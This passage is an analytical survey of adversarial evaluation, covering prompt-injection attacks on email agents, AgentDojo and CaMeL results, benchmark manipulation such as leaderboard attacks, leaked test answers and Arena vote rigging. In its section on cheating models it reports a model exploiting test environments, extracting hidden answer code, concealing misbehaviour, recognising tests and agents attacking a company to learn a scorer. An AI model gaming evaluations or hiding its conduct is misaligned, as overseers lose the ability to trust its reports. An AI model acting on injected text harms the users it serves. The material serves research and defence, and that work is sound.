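In all of these cases, the attacker needs no access to the assistant. He only has to send an email, and the victim is the user. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an injection that makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads like a worm.

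### AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo to measure how well agents resist prompt injection while doing useful work. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. Each has ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives

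40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

security cases from 97 user tasks. The attacker's text appears in data that the agent retrieves during the task, such as an email or a web page.

A short program for each task checks the outcome by comparing the environment before and after the agent acts and, where necessary, reading the agent's answer. Another program checks whether the attacker succeeded. A language-model judge would be easier to extend to new tasks, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a successful injection might hijack the judge as well.

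AgentDojo reports three numbers: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of security cases where it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects, and the share where the attacker succeeds. All three matter because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero.

The original results, from 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. Without an attack, every model completed less than 66% of the tasks, and attacks against the best agents succeeded in less than 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task too.

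*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the benchmark for groups of agents that delegate work to each other, with 949 security cases. Without special protection, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and in none against GPT-5.5. They succeeded in 2.1% against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so its low figure is weak evidence of resistance. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. In a large public competition, attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested.

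### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and k = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem, and the calculation supports that description.

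Some developers now publish results for repeated attempts in their system cards, which describe how they tested a model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures for a 2025 model. The last column is calculated from the rate for one attempt.

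| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so only the last two rows are comparable. In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than independent attempts would have. For Opus 4.6, independent attempts would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt.

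A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%. After 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak one and failed in the rest, so the average is about 10%, not the 63% the formula gives. This lower average is not reassuring if an attacker can find the weak scenario. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's success, because an attacker who learns from failures may do better on later attempts.

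The results also depend heavily on the model's environment. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but single attempts in the graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. For Opus 4.8, it reports that single attempts by an adaptive attacker in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, and that safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. These figures don't show that the newer model is less secure in coding environments, since the attacks may have been stronger.

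According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones users meet, we could be 95% confident that the same attacks would succeed in less than about 2.3% of them. This calculation doesn't cover attacks the testers didn't try.

The Opus 5 system card also compares other developers' models on the test with 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The differences are large, but Anthropic published the comparison and helped develop the test, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a trade report. TechFeed adds that the test consists of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. If testers collected those attacks in advance, the 2.0% for Opus 5 measures resistance to known attacks,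 and new attacks designed for Opus 5 may succeed more often.

### Defences that had only faced old attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team also ran a competition with over 500 participants. In one comparison, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none.

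Tramèr and colleagues found much the same result for thirteen image defences in 2020. Nasr and colleagues think evaluation is worse for language models now than it was for images a decade ago, because researchers often reuse a fixed collection of old attacks or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it.

The study's attackers had a lot of computing power, and the study did not measure how difficult each defence was to break. A success rate of 90% therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary criminal would do as well. A defence that makes attacks harder could still be worth having, but a buyer can't tell how much harder from a near-zero success rate for old attacks.

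### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reports. But a model may not need to resist every injection if the system around it limits the damage. Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing applications on the assumption that some injections will succeed, for example by using several models with different permissions.

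CaMeL, a design from 2025, does this with two models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but never the emails. It writes a program that fixes which tools the system may use and in what order. A separate, quarantined model processes the emails and returns information, such as a summary, but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of information came from and can enforce rules, such as not sending private data to anyone who isn't entitled to read it.

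If the office manager asks for a summary, the program contains no step that forwards a contract, and nothing in the fake supplier's email can add one. But the email can make the quarantined model write the wrong bank account into the summary. CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than the text. Other designs have a similar gap. Villa and colleagues note that Progent, which restricts an agent's use of tools, does not address attacks on what the agent writes.

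Untrusted text can also determine which of several planned actions the system takes. If the program includes "pay the invoice if it is overdue", a false claim in an email could trigger the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their definition of security permits it. A stricter definition would forbid untrusted text from affecting what the system does or outputs. An email assistant could hardly meet that definition, since its summaries are supposed to depend on the emails.

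CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, and an instruction hidden in the database did not change either agent's plan. But the coordinating agent put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its written request to a messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent then also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

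The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. The table shows how much this reduces performance on ordinary tasks with no attack, and how often attacks succeed without protection.

| Model | Tasks completed, no protection | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL | Attack success, no protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
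| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because they resembled a known security test, so its task figures cover only the other 45. Most of the task figures have a margin of error of 5 to 10 percentage points. With CaMeL in each agent, attacks succeeded in at most 0.5% of cases for any model, and with multi-CaMeL none succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the current implementation can miss some indirect ways for untrusted data to affect a value, so it may not always deliver the guarantee.

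Most of the lost tasks fail because the planning model must commit to a program before the data has been read. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in an email can take an extra step, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its program allows. Stronger models seem better at planning for surprises. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success rate only from 87.5% to 79.5%, but it reduced Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.9%.

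For GPT-4.1, multi-CaMeL prevents attacks that would otherwise succeed more than a third of the time, but the agent then completes less than a third as many tasks. For GPT-5.5, it lowers task completion by about 21 percentage points on the same benchmark and has no measured benefit, because no attack succeeded without it. The case for using it with GPT-5.5 therefore depends on attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Such attacks seem likely to exist, given the results of Nasr and colleagues, so completing fewer tasks is probably acceptable for an agent that can move money, but may not be for one that only sorts public documents.

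## Can the test itself be attacked?

A buyer who compares two assistants by their benchmark scores uses those scores to predict how well each will do in her own office. Some people would profit if her prediction were wrong. A developer can adapt a model to the test, which violates an assumption behind the usual statistical guarantees. Outsiders can influence rankings that depend on public votes. A model that writes and runs programs may also get credit for a task without doing it.

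### 56% without knowing anything

Suppose a competition publishes 10,000 yes-or-no questions, hides the answers, and tells each team the score of every answer sheet it submits. A participant who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 sheets of random answers. The sheets score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. He reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. Then he answers each question with the majority vote of all 400 sheets.

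A random sheet's score is on average 0.4 points away from 50%, so after the reversals a typical sheet is right about 50.4% of the questions. On any one question, an average of 201.6 of the 400 sheets are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right if more than 200 are, which has a probability of about

Φ(1.6/10) ≈ 56%,

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's margin on 10,000 questions was 1.4 points. The participant has beaten chance by six points, and with 1,600 sheets he would reach about 62%.

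*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a slightly weaker version of the attack, which discards the low-scoring sheets and would score between 54% and 55% here. Blum and Hardt simulated it on a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final sheet scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but got about half of the other 8,000 right. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, bases its final ranking on labels held back like those 8,000, so the attack would not win a prize. But the public ranking would be wrong until the competition ended, and many benchmarks have no second set of labels.

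### The Ladder

The participant needs a precise score for every submission. Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a margin η, only if the submission beats the participant's previous best by more than η. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

Among 400 random sheets, the expected number that beat all earlier ones is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/400 ≈ 6.6.

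So even with a margin of zero, the participant would see his score change only six or seven times. He would learn only that the other sheets were no better than his best so far, so he wouldn't know which ones to reverse.

After k submissions on n labels, the attack can make an ordinary leaderboard wrong by an amount that grows with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

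(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

which hardly grows with k. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every submission. A large η also hides small but real improvements, so they offer a version that sets the margin from the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

Running one Ladder for each team works only if each team has one account. The version that sets its own margin gives every account a precise first score, so someone with 400 accounts could still carry out the attack by submitting one sheet from each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each position in the ranking instead, which doesn't depend on who submits what.

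They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's own, because the teams had hardly overfitted to the public labels. An engineer who uses the test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder. This practice may also help explain why Recht and colleagues found little sign that years of tuning had inflated ImageNet scores.

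### Answers in the training data

A developer may not need feedback from the test if the answers are already in the model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train on public text and code, and many benchmarks come from the same sources.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 public software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. It passes if its fix satisfies tests that it cannot see. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark, explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it stopped reporting scores on it.

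To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much of them. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original programmers' repair or exact details of the problem's text. In one case, Gemini recited the repair when given little more than the problem's identification number. The audit doesn't estimate what share of the 500 problems leaked, so nobody can subtract the effect from published scores.

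Engineers also reviewed 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't ask for. The 59.4% applies only to the reviewed problems, which the engineers chose because models often failed them. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

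Faulty tests make leaked answers more useful, because a model may need to know an unstated requirement to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. Those 31 problems are 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so knowledge of this sort could raise a score by as much as half a year of apparent progress, though the audit does not show that it caused that progress. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

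### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena has no answer key to leak. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The platform then fits a score Q to each model so that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s)),

where s sets the scale. On the scale used for chess ratings, which the platform follows, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

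Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers were testing many variants of a model privately and publishing a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. If Q̂₁, …, Q̂_N are the measured scores of N variants, then

E[max(Q̂₁, …, Q̂_N)] > E[Q̂ᵢ],

even if the variants are identical, because each measurement includes some luck. To check this, the team entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be chance, but a developer would be free to publish the 1069. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical variants would come out about 20 points too high on average.

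Variants that really differ could gain more. Singh and colleagues simulated this too, but one part of their paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, and another gives about 100 points for ten. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the platform, objects that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes. It estimates a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in. It also says any developer may test several variants if the platform has capacity.

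*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that makes the same case, separates luck from real differences between variants. It treats choosing a better variant as legitimate because benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. LMArena seems right about luck, since new votes will correct it. Real differences are more of a problem, because a developer who picks the variant that voters like best gets an accurate measure of how much voters like it but a worse guide to its other qualities.

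Llama 4 shows how this can mislead a buyer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. The platform then added the version that people could download. Willison also objected that the platform's response to the paper did not address unpublished scores. If a developer withdraws 26 variants and publishes one, readers don't learn how the withdrawn variants scored.

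Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the critics disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena's September 2025 policy still lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, but LMArena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

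Developers can also train on the conversations they collect from LMArena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of these conversations in one model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much in the live ranking.

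### Votes from people who recognise the model

Someone who can tell which anonymous reply came from a particular model can promote that model by voting for it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that identifying the reply is often easy. The researchers collected replies to the same prompts from 22 models and trained a simple classifier on the words in those replies. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised a given model's replies with over 95% accuracy. The researchers reported the attack to the platform in August 2024 and tested the rest of it only in simulation, using records of past votes.

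Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. To cast them, the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts, because his model appeared in only a small share of the pairs. Raising the lowest-ranked model by four places took 381 votes, since it had fewer genuine votes to outweigh. Another simulation, in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), improved rankings with only hundreds of votes. Its attacker also voted on pairs that didn't include his model, which could change its rank because each model's score depends on the results of the others. This worked much better than voting only when his model appeared.

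The attack's total cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector,

where N is the number of actions, m is the number that the platform allows per account, and the three c's are the costs of an account, an action and the classifier. Without any defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the total is about $440, nearly all of it for the classifier.

The proposed countermeasures raise the other two terms. Requiring users to log in makes accounts more expensive, and limiting the actions per account means the attacker needs more accounts. The platform could also require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, before each vote. It could ignore repeated prompts, so that the attacker has to write a new prompt and train a new classifier for each action, at about $2.20 per action. For 206,000 prompts, the total is roughly $453,000, or a thousand times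 the undefended cost. A developer promoting its own model might avoid most of that expense by giving the model a secret mark or a backdoor that makes its replies easy to recognise.

A platform can also look for users whose votes differ too much from everyone else's. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever his model is absent, but not one who follows the public ranking instead. One proposed defense is to publish a ranking with small random errors, so that the platform can detect an attacker who copies it. Everyone else would then see a less accurate ranking. None of these measures would stop someone with enough money to hire large numbers of real voters.

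Chatbot Arena already had protection against bots at the time of the study, so the $440 is an estimate of the cost of attacking an undefended site, not Chatbot Arena itself. Its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking at that time.

### When the tested model cheats

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried in June 2026 to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

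The result depends almost entirely on how one scores those runs:

| Detected cheating counts as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its standard rule gives the 11.3 hours.

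Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator discards the four cheating runs. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those four tasks honestly. Discarding the runs assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the other six, which may be too generous if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Discarding runs also removes data, and left METR with none for several of its most informative long tasks.

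Other models have this problem too. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a Secure AI Now newsletter article, reports METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks involved cheating. A program that checked only the final result would have counted all the cheating runs as successes.

A model can also distort a test by recognising it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. To see why this matters, take an invented model that breaks a rule in 1% of runs when it thinks someone is testing it and in 10% of runs otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is

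0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%,

while the rate in ordinary use is close to 10%.

Cheating can also extend beyond the task. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

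### Is such a model an adversary?

A malware author knows that the filter's owner wants to stop him, but a model that exploits a faulty scorer may not be trying to deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, so if the scorer rewards shortcuts, a model can learn to take them without any aim beyond the score. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often models cheat, so some cheating may come from unclear rules.

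Whether a model wants anything in the ordinary sense makes little difference to someone designing a test, because "a high score" is a good enough statement of the adversary's goal in a threat model either way. Similarly, Blum and Hardt's proof treats the participant as any rule for choosing the next submission from earlier ones and their scores, so it covers both honest engineers and cheats.

Intent matters more for predicting what the model will do next. A model that took a shortcut because nobody had ruled it out will probably stop if the instructions forbid it, whereas one that hides its shortcuts may respond to stricter checks by hiding them better. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. It seems reasonable to call any model that exploits its scorer an adversary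 of the test, but to call it deceptive only if there is evidence of concealment like this.

### Hidden tests, transcripts and outside evaluators

Hiding a test is a good defence against leaked answers until the questions get out. An evaluator who sends the questions to a model on its developer's servers reveals them to the developer. Hiding the answers doesn't prevent Blum and Hardt's attack, in which the attacker learns about them from the scores alone, or stop a developer from publishing only its best result. It also may not stop a model that can search the test environment from finding the answers.

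Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on private evaluators, organisations that keep some or all of their testing methods secret. Engineers could find the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and the tests. If a private benchmark had the same faults, a developer would see only that its model had failed.

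Reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote, can expose cheating that the final result doesn't show, but only if the reviewer recognises it. If 20 of 100 apparently successful runs involved cheating, a reviewer who catches 16 of them will report 84 successes, when the true number is 80. If the next model cheats just as often but hides it better, the same reviewer might catch only four and report 96 successes. Cheating would seem to have fallen by three quarters. METR has a similar worry. It is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough to detect, and says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less. Review also depends on a record the model cannot edit.

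Independent evaluators can stop a developer from choosing which results to publish only if their agreement with the developer allows it. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

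Even a fully independent evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model has stopped cheating or has learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish this, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to the training runs that reinforced it, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

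## Which adversary should an evaluation assume?

Suppose the vendor of the malware filter pays two teams to attack it. One team gets a month and a copy of the filter, including its parameters. The other can only submit ten files and see the verdicts. The first team gets almost every malicious file through, while the second does little better than the 5% that pass without an attack. A hospital considering the filter needs to know which team its attackers resemble, and researchers disagree about what to assume.

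### An attacker who knows the system

Cryptographers usually assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except its secret keys. One reason to assume the same about a model's attacker is that secrecy often fails. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) points out that information about a classifier may leak, and that outsiders can often learn it from the classifier's decisions. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek) considers it unrealistic to assume that attackers start with perfect knowledge, but also gives efficient methods for reverse-engineering simple spam filters.

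Outsiders have been able to obtain the internals of commercial products. The antivirus program Cylance used a list of harmless software to avoid false alarms. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes how outsiders extracted the list from the program and inserted text from it into malicious files, which Cylance then labelled harmless. They needed no inside access, because antivirus companies sell their products to home users. In another case in the paper, a facial-recognition company misconfigured a web service and exposed its code and training data to the public.

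Another reason to assume a strong attacker is that weak attacks make defences look better than they are. Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that looked strong against weaker ones. A model that withstands an attacker who knows everything also withstands one who knows less and can make only the same changes. The defender also usually has to move first. For example, a filter already installed on customers' computers stays the same while attackers study it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that if attackers committed to a method first, the defender could collect examples of it and train on them.

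### Knocking over the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues object mainly to the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make unnoticeable changes and found none, though examples for their other categories of attack were easier to find.

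| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that security guards would not question |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

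People who watch an illegal stream don't mind if the pirate crops the video or films it from a television screen. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. Both methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known defence for MNIST digits that nobody had broken within its limit on pixel changes. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit readable, the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, used no information about the model and typically needed only six attempts to find an error.

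An attacker may not need to alter an input. He can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The malware filter misses 5% of unaltered malicious files, so an attacker with 20 unrelated malicious programs has a 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64% chance of getting at least one through. If a defence against small changes raised that miss rate to 10%, his chance would be 88%.

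So an evaluation that assumes the attacker has full knowledge but makes only tiny changes is not a worst case. The two assumptions are independent, and the objection to assuming tiny changes is much stronger than the objection to assuming full knowledge. For the malware filter, it seems reasonable to give the attacker a copy of the filter and allow any edit that leaves the malware working.

### What attackers do to deployed systems

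Other researchers doubt the assumption of full knowledge. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and some of the rest used tricks known for decades.

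PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces cases from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists counts for tricks of this kind. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages) and blurring (23) or cropping (20) its logo. These tricks got past the model that compares pages visually, but other parts of the system still caught phishing pages.

This is good evidence that simple attacks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The samples came from cases where the detector was uncertain, so they exclude pages that it confidently passed, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they ask whether real attackers compute gradients.

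They also argue that evaluators should test the whole system. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the outer ones block large-scale attempts such as repeated queries. The final decision is delayed and combines several layers, so an attacker can't easily learn from it. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about Proofpoint, an email security company. Outsiders trained a copy of its spam filter on information that the product placed in emails and used the copy to evade the original, but did not attack the rest of the detection system.

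Network intrusion detectors are probably even harder for outsiders to study. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers don't have a deployed detector's gradients, and that operators don't design these detectors for outsiders to query.

An attacker can do without gradients, as the Square attack on images does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that someone attacking a malware detector could search with random changes in much the same way. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, a security vendor's description of phishing techniques, reports that criminals use kits that automatically vary a page's layout, logos and colours to defeat image comparison. In a Chinese case that Raff and colleagues describe, criminals had no reason to keep their changes small. They used stolen photographs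 and deepfakes to pass a government office's face check, and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices.

### How much do incident records miss?

The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database takes its incidents from news articles, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that databases like this miss what the media don't cover and over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world.

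A successful evasion is especially unlikely to make the news, because the victim may never notice it. Suppose that 1,000 malicious files get past a company's filter by means of adversarial examples. If victims discover one in a hundred, the press reports one in ten of those, and investigators work out the method in one in ten of the reported cases, the expected number in the database is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1.

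These rates are invented, but they show that an empty record is compatible with a great many attacks.

Larger collections don't necessarily solve this. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 incidents involving language models, of which 6,639 have usable labels. About 95% of the labelled incidents come from databases of software vulnerabilities. These databases list flaws and their repairs whether or not anyone has exploited the flaws, so they are better evidence of what attackers could do than of what they have done.

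*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners meant to capture incidents the media had missed, concluded that attacks on machine learning were less common than other security incidents. But practitioners may not have been looking for attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 72 participants had little awareness of such threats, and Raff and colleagues cite one in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

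Developers have much fuller records of their own systems, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse records that stay internal. The EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems with systemic risk to report serious incidents, which should help somewhat. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes that reports on agents also cover what the agent read from and wrote to its memory and which tasks it delegated, so that investigators can trace where a breach began.

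### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff and colleagues accept that attacks happen but think that most companies can manage the risk more cheaply in other ways. They compare an ordinary model with accuracy A to a robust one with accuracy A − z. A share p of all inputs come from attackers, who always fool the ordinary model. The robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others. If every error costs the same, and training costs are left out, the two models do equally well when

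z = pA.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on unattacked inputs, and 1% of inputs are attacks that always fool it, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate overall to be worth using. Training costs weaken the case for it.

However, the result depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If an ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a, the formula becomes

z = p c_a A / ((1 − p) c_n + p c_a).

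If c_a = 100 c_n and attacks still make up 1% of inputs, z is about 48 percentage points, so even a robust model with 48% accuracy would be preferable. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, z falls to about 0.9 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, as when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't return it.

Real robust models also make errors under attack, which weakens the case for using them. In the RobustBench results for CIFAR-10, the best robust model is 1.1 points less accurate than the ordinary model on ordinary inputs, but its accuracy under attack is 73.71% rather than 0%. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is better when attackers supply more than about 1.5% of inputs. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues but disagrees with part of it, recommends this kind of comparison.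 In his example, one defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

An operator can also try to lower p. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring users to register, adding rules that don't depend on the model, and retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working. They also recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If about 300 checks find no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that p is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks with no attacks found.

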